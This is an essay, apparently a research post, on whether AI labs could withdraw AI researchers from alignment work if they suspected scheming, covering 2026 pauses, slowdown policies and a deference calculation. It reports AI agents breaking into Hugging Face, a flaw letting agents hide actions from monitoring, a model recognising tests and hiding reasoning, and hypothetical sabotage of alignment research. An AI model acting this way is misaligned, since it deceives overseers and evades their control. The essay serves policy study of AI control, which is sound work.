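OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how large the cost was or how long the delays lasted. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference being monitored, and this extra computing is still needed after the pauses end. The two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days altogether, so they could have delayed OpenAI by no more than about 25 days, even if all its other research had stopped too.

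Amodei seems too generous to his own company, Anthropic, in calling its delay "very substantial." Lotz reports that his reason was how close together American frontier companies are. He would be right if Anthropic had lost six weeks of progress, but the AI Futures Project's model suggests that such a delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because other research continues.

No rival seems to have overtaken either company because of a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, as 9to5Google reported. Anthropic and Google must have been preparing these models well before OpenAI stopped. In late October, Mowshowitz thought that Argon, which was still under evaluation, was almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5. If OpenAI's pause helped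 its rivals, the effect is more likely to appear in their later models.

Anthropic's revenue seems like better evidence of a cost, but its slower growth has plenty of other possible explanations. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but only 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company paused some of its training environments that summer. Mowshowitz mentions that people disliked several Claude models, that one had problems with data retention, that Astra was impressive and that use may fall in the third quarter anyway. OpenAI also made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

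Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI makes it even harder to blame the pauses. OpenAI paused training twice in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was the one that struggled. Anthropic's pretraining delay can't have reduced its revenue that quarter, because the company hadn't planned to start the run until November.

Market share figures don't help much either. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, openly available models processed over half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The slowdowns can explain little of this change because the comparison covers only their first weeks.

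Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, according to Tech Trenches. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the rise was a reaction to the essay.

If the pretraining delay costs Anthropic revenue, the loss will come later. More than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so releasing a model late could delay revenue. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could do this and leave it behind its competitors. In a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, it also said that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. These warnings show that Anthropic's managers understand the harm a long pause could do, but they are not evidence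 that the harm has happened, because companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly for legal protection.

A paused laboratory also has to keep paying for its computers. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money whatever happens to its business. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, so it could easily afford to pause for a few weeks, but a year-long pause would be much harder to explain to shareholders.

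The pauses may have done the laboratories little harm, or the harm may not have appeared yet. The published figures aren't enough to determine which, let alone to estimate what a laboratory would lose by withdrawing its AI researchers for six months.

### Whether outsiders could check

Outsiders can't easily tell whether these delays happened as described. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that the company rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

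He has similar doubts about the 14-day rule. Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check whether Anthropic follows it, or keep a log of which jobs use the new model. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful to customers, so a team in a hurry could classify that project as exempt without lying.

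A company could also describe a delay as caution when it would have happened anyway, perhaps because the data or the hardware wasn't ready. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't rule it out. Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic presented a delay as a risk to investors before it listed its shares, then as an example of responsible behaviour 11 days after. The author admits that he can't prove anyone planned this.

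OpenAI's September pause was no easier to check, since the company announced its end three weeks late. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

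The best reply to these doubts is that independent evaluators could work inside the companies. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. With this access, evaluators could check company records to see when a training run started and which jobs used a new model, and could judge whether a project was really safety work. The review at OpenAI is a good sign because it shows that outsiders with access can find serious problems.

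However, even a well-placed evaluator would struggle to confirm a delay, because they would need to see the company's plan before the company changed it. An evaluator who arrived at Anthropic in December could confirm that pretraining hadn't started, but would have to rely on old documents to learn that it was planned for November. The 14-day rule is easier to check because the waiting period begins when training ends, and the company's records should show that date.

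Evaluators also need permission to publish their findings, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that they may not always get it. An evaluator could still publish a one-line statement that the company had kept to its waiting period, which would reveal no trade secrets.

### How far this was from withdrawal

The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to the danger that models would break into other systems or be stolen. Neither company said it had stopped trusting the alignment research its AI systems produced, and most of the slowdowns did not include that research.

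| Slowdown | Length | AI's part in alignment research meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks | Limited at first, then among the first work to resume |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Until 28 August | No limit from the hold itself |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | 11 days | Apparently no tool use by the most capable models |
| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | No general limit announced |
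| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | No limit on existing models |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Exempt, even for the newest model |

OpenAI's second pause came closest to a withdrawal. If the company applied it as widely as it announced, its alignment researchers went 11 days without their best models for most practical work, though they could presumably still use older ones. At a speed ratio of 1.9, a laboratory would lose about five days of progress in 11 days without AI. OpenAI was evidently prepared to lose that much. But it always expected to resume using the models once it had secured its systems, and it could test whether they were secure. A laboratory that suspected its AI of faking research results would find it harder to decide when to resume.

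Anthropic's two-week waiting period keeps a new model out of capabilities research but lets it do alignment research immediately, which is almost the opposite of withdrawing AI from alignment research. The policy makes sense as a speed limit because it gives safety work a head start. But it is a poor precaution against a scheming model, because Anthropic has had very little time to learn whether it can trust the model, and the model can already work on the research that's supposed to find out.

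Both companies could still supervise such work closely, and the exemption would then do little harm. But OpenAI is relying more on AI to keep other AI safe. It says it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". This may well be the only way to keep up with increasingly capable hackers, but it also means the company would have more work to take back from those models if it stopped trusting them.

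The companies also had unusually clear reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody could argue that the alarm was false. Sabotaged alignment research, by contrast, might leave no victim to report it and no network log to reveal it. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of its evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

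OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty before it released Astra in September. According to 80,000 Hours, about half the time the model recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A release is a different decision from a withdrawal, but managers would face the same temptation to treat an inconclusive result as permission to carry on.

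Anthropic's pretraining delay shows that a company can act without waiting for a disaster. But the delay, which moved the start of a training run from November to January, let its staff and AI systems continue nearly all their other research. Taking AI out of research for several months would be much harder for the business. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Removing AI from research would suspend that plan, which the delay left intact.

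## Can a coordinated slowdown make withdrawal affordable?

A laboratory can lose trust in its AI researchers in a day. An audit might find that they have been hiding results, and managers would have to decide that same day whether to keep using them. Governments are much slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Even a popular law usually takes months to pass, and a treaty can take years.

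A slowdown that starts after a laboratory withdraws may come too late to help. At a speed ratio of 3, a laboratory that withdraws while its rivals keep automating falls two-thirds of a month further behind every month. If a law imposing the slowdown took a year to pass, the laboratory would already be eight months behind when the slowdown began. A slowdown can therefore support a fallback only if it is already in force when the laboratory stops trusting its AI researchers, or if companies and governments have agreed beforehand how to start one.

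More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for this sort of preparation in July 2026. They wanted governments to have the tools ready before anyone needed them, but they were not calling for a pause, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

### Standing limits and brakes

A standing limit applies whether or not anyone has found a problem. If every company has to do its research with older models or less computing power, AI researchers contribute less everywhere, and a company that gives them up loses less. That company doesn't have to convince anyone that it found a problem, or even share its evidence. But the limit slows everyone's research even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a company that returns to human-led work still falls behind rivals that use as much AI as the limit allows.

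A coordinated slowdown can be designed to start only when someone triggers it, which places little burden on companies before then. Once triggered, it slows every company to roughly the pace of the one that stopped trusting its AI alignment researchers. But someone needs the authority to trigger it, and rivals have a strong incentive to dispute whether the warning is real.

Suppose AI makes research three times as fast as people working alone. Suppose also that a waiting period reduces this to 2.5 times while it lasts, because companies have to rely on their previous model, and that a rule allowing only much older models reduces it to 1.8 times. A laboratory goes back to human-led work for six months, just as its rival finishes training a new model.

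| Rule that applies to the rival | Rival's pace (people alone = 1) | Months behind after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.0 |
| 90-day waiting period | 2.5 for three months, then 3 | 3.5 |
| Much older models only | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Brake that returns everyone to human-led work | 1 | 0 |
| The same brake, two months late | 3 for two months, then 1 | 1.3 |

The waiting period hardly helps, because it stops the rival from speeding up but lets the rival keep the AI researchers it already has. The late brake works better than either standing limit in this example, but it would have no effect if it took six months to start.

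### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law for every frontier AI company in the United States. The proposal is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The first three of Amodei's five principles would give outsiders better information. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

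The other two would slow companies down. One is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would start whenever a company trained a significantly more capable model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes the last principle, pacing the frontier, as a choice between two methods. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or bar them from training and deploying models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method and would let an agency set the capability thresholds.

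As the table shows, the waiting period alone would leave a withdrawing laboratory badly exposed to competition. But Amodei would also let the agency extend the wait to a year for every company if a laboratory reported that its AI had been sabotaging research. This is the closest his proposal comes to a coordinated slowdown. Rivals could still use AI researchers that had already completed the wait, so they would keep their present pace but not speed up.

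The government's power to block training would be stronger. An agency could order a rival to stop, but only if it judged the rival's own model an unacceptable risk. Lifland quotes Amodei as wanting a well-defined process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process is a sensible protection for companies, but it would take time, and a laboratory may want to keep its evidence of sabotage secret.

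The power covers training and internal use as well as releases. This matters because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes. If a regulator could only stop releases, a rival could keep its AI researchers working.

### Caps on research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit research directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers American lawmakers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The next option sets minimum shares of computing power, for instance 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide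 what counts as safety research.

Instead of using the shares, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some minimum time earlier, perhaps nine months. The last option is a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether a company stayed below it. Lifland and colleagues consider this option ideal but hard to do well.

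Of the four measures, the pause is the most natural way to slow down, but it would also prevent the withdrawing laboratory from running experiments to find out what went wrong. The laboratory would do better under the minimum shares, which keep safety research going. But it might need one of the limited exceptions to publication, because a full account of how its AI escaped detection could teach other AIs to do the same.

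Cutting computing power also lowers the speed ratio, because it lengthens the waits that AI can't shorten. In the earlier 100-day project, AI does 90 days of work 12 times faster. If the other ten days are waiting time and a cap on computing power triples them, the project takes 37.5 days with AI and 120 without. The ratio falls from 5.7 to 3.2, so a laboratory that withdraws loses less speed.

Some discoveries need little computing power, which weakens any cap on it. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. His analysis suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But the computing power needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles each year, so a cap might become more effective over time.

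The same group has strongly opposed Amodei's preference for safety thresholds. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises any scheme that lets a company continue as long as it can persuade auditors that its model is safe. He compares this to driving at a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. He adds that a thief could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, before its developer deploys it.

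His other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let companies proceed, and might approve dangerous projects. He seems right about a company that wants to continue. But a safety case could be useful after one laboratory had found sabotage, because its rivals would have to explain why the same thing couldn't happen to them.

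As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month delay before companies use new models for AI research, severe cuts in research computing, or a ban on using models made after January 2026 for such research. Of the three, the ban would come closest to slowing rivals to the pace of a laboratory that had withdrawn. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in early 2026, so going back to models from that time would make AI an assistant again.

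### A ceiling on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

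They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The score depends on the text and on how each company divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

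A ceiling would help a laboratory that withdrew close to it. Rivals could catch up but not go past the ceiling, so the laboratory would lose at most its lead. And if its evidence showed that sabotage could get past the monitors that everyone relied on, no rival could honestly claim to be ready for the next level. A laboratory that withdrew well below the ceiling would not get this help.

The proposal is still far from being a rule. Pachocki had suggested common limits on 22 November without specifying the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. UA.News points out that OpenAI also doesn't explain what governments would do, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

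### International agreements

All the American laws above would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) took a broader approach, suggesting that leading developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in frontier capabilities and that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect the largest projects.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A (different from Greenblatt's scenario of the same name) is more ambitious. According to Semafor's *View*, the United States and China would together pause frontier research for a couple of years while the industry prepared to continue safely. People could still use existing models and build businesses on them. The plan also describes elaborate ways to stop countries from cheating.

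A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which its supporters call Plan S, would go further by banning work towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and prohibited some kinds of research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

While either agreement held, a laboratory could withdraw its AI researchers without much fear of losing a race. But neither agreement could take effect quickly enough after an alarm. Lifland would therefore have America pause its research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

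| Instrument | Whom it binds | What starts it | How outsiders check it | What rivals do if one laboratory withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | American frontier companies | A more capable model | Embedded evaluators | Keep their existing AI researchers |
| Power to block training | American frontier companies | An agency's finding of unacceptable risk | Tests and audits | Stop only if the agency acts against them too |
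| Limits on research computing | American frontier companies | A law or order | Auditors count chip use | Slow down but keep some AI help |
| Ceiling on capability | Companies that agree to it | A model reaches a threshold | Perplexity scores and monitoring tests | Catch up to the ceiling |
| Plan A or Plan S | America, China and other members | A treaty | Inspectors track chips | Hold back under the same treaty |

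### How auditors would check a limit

Computing power is easier to check than most things about AI because chips are physical objects and only a few companies own large numbers of them. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or soon.

Suppose auditors have to enforce the 70% and 25% minimums at a company with 100,000 chips. They first confirm the number of chips from purchase records, visits to data centres and electricity use. The chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The auditors then collect logs of every job and add up the chip-hours. If a day's logs account for only 2 million, they ask how the other 400,000 were used.

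Next, the auditors sort the jobs. At least 1.68 million chip-hours should match requests from paying customers, and another 600,000 should match published safety work. That leaves 120,000 for everything else, equal to 5,000 chips running all day. To catch false logs, the auditors rerun parts of a sample of jobs on hardware they trust and compare the results. Small differences are normal because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output twice. The auditors also have to look for computers the company rents elsewhere or hasn't declared.

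Sorting the jobs is the weak point. Companies run models to serve customers, but also during reinforcement learning, so an auditor who separated only training from inference could mistake a large training programme for work done for customers. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of inference scaling on governance depend heavily on which of these uses grows. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game.

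A large training run is much easier to detect than the use of a model for research, because the run occupies thousands of chips for months. A model that helps with research may use little computing power, and its work looks like any other programming. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would have to know which model wrote a piece of code and whether that code was for a customer, a safety project or the next model. Nobody could review everything that Anthropic's tens of thousands of agents do. A company could also train an older, permitted model on the outputs of its newest one, which would give it much of the benefit without technically breaking the rule.

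Embedded evaluators could catch some of this if they saw everything employees see. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the companies have not given them that access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Verifying the use of AI in another country would be harder, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' code.

The limits that are easiest to check therefore help a withdrawing laboratory least. A rival that has to postpone a training run can keep its AI researchers working in the meantime. Limiting the computing power used for research is a reasonable compromise, because it still affects research and auditors can check it by counting chips. Verification methods may improve. IFP, the think tank that estimated how far distillation helps China, wants the American government and industry to develop verification technology together, including a data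 centre that outsiders could verify completely.

### Would rivals believe the evidence?

A coordinated slowdown is easiest to start if rivals accept that the warning applies to them too. They have good reason to, since their own AI researchers may have the same fault.

In the illustrative figures for the race between two laboratories, a laboratory should withdraw at an 18% suspicion of scheming if its rival slows down too, but only at 86% if the rival rushes. Suppose a rival starts with a 10% suspicion of its own AI and would raise it to 50% if it knew that the reported sabotage was real. If it thinks the report has a 20% chance of being true, its suspicion rises to 18%, which is just enough to join a shared slowdown. Even if it were certain the report was true, its 50% suspicion would not justify withdrawing alone. A brake that guarantees everyone else will slow down can therefore make weak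 evidence enough to justify withdrawal, especially if the race is a stag hunt.

However, many people will suspect a ploy. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, one critic accused it of missing its schedule and then demanding a legal speed limit so that competitors would have to wait. The critic offered no evidence, but a company that has fallen behind would gain from any slowdown, whether or not its alarm was genuine.

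Westover's essay suggests a partial remedy. A company is easier to believe if it gives up an advantage now than if it promises to stop later. A leading laboratory that has already withdrawn its AI researchers has shown that it is worried, because its lead shrinks while it waits for an answer. The same step by a trailing laboratory is much weaker evidence of concern.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because persuading rivals might require a laboratory to reveal how it trains its models and how its monitors failed. It could instead give a test to the evaluators inside each company, who would run it on that company's models and report only the result. The laboratory could then keep its evidence private without asking rivals to trust its warning. But a test for one kind of sabotage may miss another, and a scheming model that recognised the test could pass it.

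Companies would also need permission to act together. Amodei writes in his September essay, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wants companies to set voluntary standards without waiting for new laws. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

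### Objections to slowing down together

Anyone who can stop every AI company has great power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Fixed limits reduce the danger because an official has little discretion over a nine-month age limit for models but a lot over whether a safety case is convincing. Lifland and colleagues concede that their own risk threshold would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. A brake always needs some judgment, since somebody has to decide whether an alarm is real, so it would be safer if the brake expired after three months unless a second body renewed it. IFP observes that doing nothing is also risky,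 because a company that automated its research far ahead of everyone else could gain dangerous power too.

The objection American politicians raise most readily is the fear of losing to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason to think a limit on computing power would set a company back less than it seems to. Each step up in capability needs several times more computing power, so a company that gives up half of its computing power doesn't lose half of its lead.

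As a rough calculation from IFP's estimates, if having 16 times as much computing power adds 13 months to a lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. Halving American companies' research computing would then shorten their lead by about three months, and halving it again would take away another three. They could absorb the first cut more easily than the second. A slowdown that also took away their AI researchers would shorten the lead further, so this calculation supports a standing cap better than it supports a long return to human-led work.

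Companies could also make a sudden leap when a slowdown ended, because chips would have kept improving and researchers would have kept having ideas. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause doesn't maximise the time people have at the most critical levels of capability, and prefers layered limits on research computing. Leicht also regards a pause that ends in a worse position as a blunder. He would combine limits on resources, safety requirements and a speed limit on progress.

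This problem is manageable if the brake lasts only a few months, because not much can build up in that time and the government could release it gradually, for example by allowing a little more research computing each month. The problem is much more serious for a pause of several years.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears almost the opposite. AI progress depends on a flood of investment, and if a pause frightened investors away, it might be very hard to restart. This contradicts the idea of a sudden leap, at least in part, because companies that have lost their funding can't buy many new chips. It is a reason to keep a brake short and to let companies go on selling their existing models.

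A slowdown may also hurt safety research. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would be bad for alignment because researchers learn a lot by testing their ideas on the most capable models. Without new models, they would have to rely on older ones or theory.

If a slowdown lets companies keep studying the models they have already trained, safety researchers would still have plenty to do. A model caught sabotaging research would be unusually valuable to study, and researchers can examine it in isolation without trusting it to do their work. Belrose's argument is stronger over several years, because future models' problems might have little in common with those of old ones.

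Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The first reason would matter much less if authoritarian states stopped too. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

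Amodei's case against a pause doesn't rule out a short brake. A brake would delay the benefits of new models, but people would keep those of existing ones. And the belief that a company can build AI safely is in doubt when its AI researchers have turned out to be untrustworthy. Amodei may not disagree, since he wants governments to be able to block training. His view that a pause is infeasible is harder to dismiss, because it depends on what governments are willing to do.

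### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

President Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first call to slow down, in September, by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House has backed milder steps. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

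Congress may be more willing to act than the President. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate.

Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to win without weakening the bill. He sees better prospects for measures both parties like, such as protecting model weights from theft, tightening export controls and perhaps requiring companies to report incidents. Those would help a laboratory share a warning, but they wouldn't slow its rivals. Representative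 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

The President might be able to order a slowdown without Congress. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog disputes this because no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, computing allocations or caps on capability. The government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, or on the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to slow a technology. An order would therefore probably end up in court, and litigation is poorly suited to a slowdown that has to take effect within weeks.

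Beijing has shown no more enthusiasm for Amodei's idea. Alberto reports that China responded in September by calling it a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China while restricting its supply of chips. China's top diplomat said in 2026 that Beijing was speeding up its own plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor.

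The two governments are at least talking about AI. IFP wants them to use the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability gains and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. If they did, they might later be able to start a slowdown within weeks. But if OpenAI or Anthropic lost trust in its AI researchers in December 2026, no law or treaty would require the other to slow down.

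## How does this change the case for deferring in the first place?

Deferring to AI alignment researchers seems less risky if the laboratory can stop. If the AIs turn out to be untrustworthy, it can take the work back and limit the damage. Companies often reason this way, as when a manager tries a new supplier without much research because she can easily return to the old one.

With AI researchers, though, the pressure that makes a laboratory defer is still there when it wants to stop. Suppose a laboratory defers because its rival is two months behind and people alone would be too slow to stay ahead. Six months later it finds signs of sabotage, but the rival is still two months behind and people are still too slow. Stopping is probably harder than not deferring would have been, because the AIs have taken over more of the research and the staff are out of practice.

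If the laboratory has a two-year lead, or a treaty binds its rivals, it can withdraw without being overtaken. But it could also have waited before deferring, and used some of that time to find out whether its AIs deserved its trust. So the right to withdraw adds least to the case for deferring when a laboratory is under the most pressure to defer. People also argue for deferring most often in that situation. Greenblatt's argument for deferring in a hurry and Carlsmith's for automating alignment research both start from a shortage of time.

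This argument has gaps, because a laboratory's circumstances can change between the two decisions and waiting may do harm even without a rival. A small calculation helps show how much these gaps matter.

### How much trust deference requires

As an illustration, suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to defer now. Its AIs are trustworthy with probability p, and deferring to trustworthy AIs is worth V. If they are untrustworthy, the laboratory finds out in time with probability d and withdraws, which is worth w. If it doesn't find out, it loses everything, which is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth

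pV + (1 − p)dw.

Not deferring now is worth v. Deferring is better when p is greater than

(v − dw) / (V − dw).

We can set V at 0.9 and d at 0.7. For the other two values, we can reuse the earlier illustration of a race, in which holding back was worth 0.2 if the rival rushed and 0.675 if the rival also slowed down. A laboratory that can use its lead to wait falls in between, say at 0.6. The last column gives the bar for a laboratory that could never withdraw.

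| Situation | Value of not deferring now (v) | Value of withdrawing later (w) | Trust needed to defer | Trust needed if withdrawal were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown possible, now or later | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 22% |
| Slowdown possible both times | 0.675 | 0.675 | 47% | 75% |
| A lead now that will be gone later | 0.6 | 0.2 | 61% | 67% |
| A lead now that will still be there later | 0.6 | 0.6 | 38% | 67% |

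In the first row, the laboratory should defer even if it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that its AIs are trustworthy. The right to withdraw reduces the confidence it needs, but it would need little anyway because holding back is so bad. If the laboratory is 50% confident in its AIs, deferring is worth 0.52, and only 0.07 of that comes from being able to withdraw. Without that right, deferring would still be worth more than twice as much as holding back.

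In the second row, at 50% confidence, the right to withdraw is worth 0.24, more than three times as much as before. Deferring is worth 0.69 with that right and 0.45 without it, while not deferring is worth 0.675, so deferring is the better choice only if the laboratory can withdraw. The ability to slow everyone down makes deferring much safer, because a laboratory that makes a mistake has something good to return to. But the laboratory could have that good thing without taking the risk, so it has much less need to defer, and even with the right to withdraw it gains only 0.015 by doing so.

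The third row should worry a company that leads today. It could defer at 38% confidence if it would still have that lead when it withdrew. It needs 61% if rivals catch up in the meantime, or if AI takes over so much of the research that stopping would use up the lead almost at once. A company that is 50% confident and wrongly assumes it will keep its lead would defer when it should wait.

### What the calculation leaves out

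In this calculation, the laboratory never withdraws from trustworthy AIs, but real tests give false alarms. Suppose the test that catches 70% of untrustworthy AIs also flags 20% of trustworthy ones, and the laboratory starts out 50% confident that its AIs are trustworthy. After an alarm, its confidence falls to 22%. Carrying on is then worth 0.22 × 0.9 = 0.2, the same as withdrawing when the rival is rushing. Had the laboratory started out any more confident, it would do better to ignore the alarm. If the rival slows down too, the laboratory should withdraw after an alarm unless it started out more than 91% confident.

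This makes the third row worse. A laboratory would give up its lead to defer to its AIs only if it already thought they were well over 50% likely to be trustworthy. At that level of confidence, a single alarm would not make it withdraw once the lead was gone. Until it has a second alarm or a better test, its right to withdraw is worth nothing, and it again needs to be at least 67% confident in its AIs before deferring.

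The calculation also treats w as fixed, though deference can reduce it. In an essay on using AI to make AI safe, Carlsmith mentions the danger of harmful delegation, in which people come to rely more on AIs and understand less of what is going on, even when the AIs behave well. He is writing about control over AI in general, but the same process would make a laboratory's fallback less useful each month.

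v may also be too high where there is no race, because about 60 million people die each year and superintelligence might save many of them if people could build it safely. Carlsmith reports in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people now alive, even a perfectly run slowdown would usually be worthwhile only if it were short, perhaps a few years at most.

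Carlsmith would wait longer because he gives a lot of weight to future generations. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years.

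The two disagree about how long to wait, but this hardly affects a laboratory deciding whether to defer. Even a few years would be much longer than the months it might need to check its AI researchers first. If no rival is trying to catch up, it can usually take those months.

### If a warning changes the politics

The argument fails if withdrawal becomes practical after a laboratory has deferred. Nobody may be willing to slow down today, but a laboratory that caught its AIs sabotaging research might persuade its rivals and the government to do so. Carlsmith thinks people rely too much on the present climate when they judge what is politically possible, and that direct evidence of danger could change that climate dramatically. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping AI development: in the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to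 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars.

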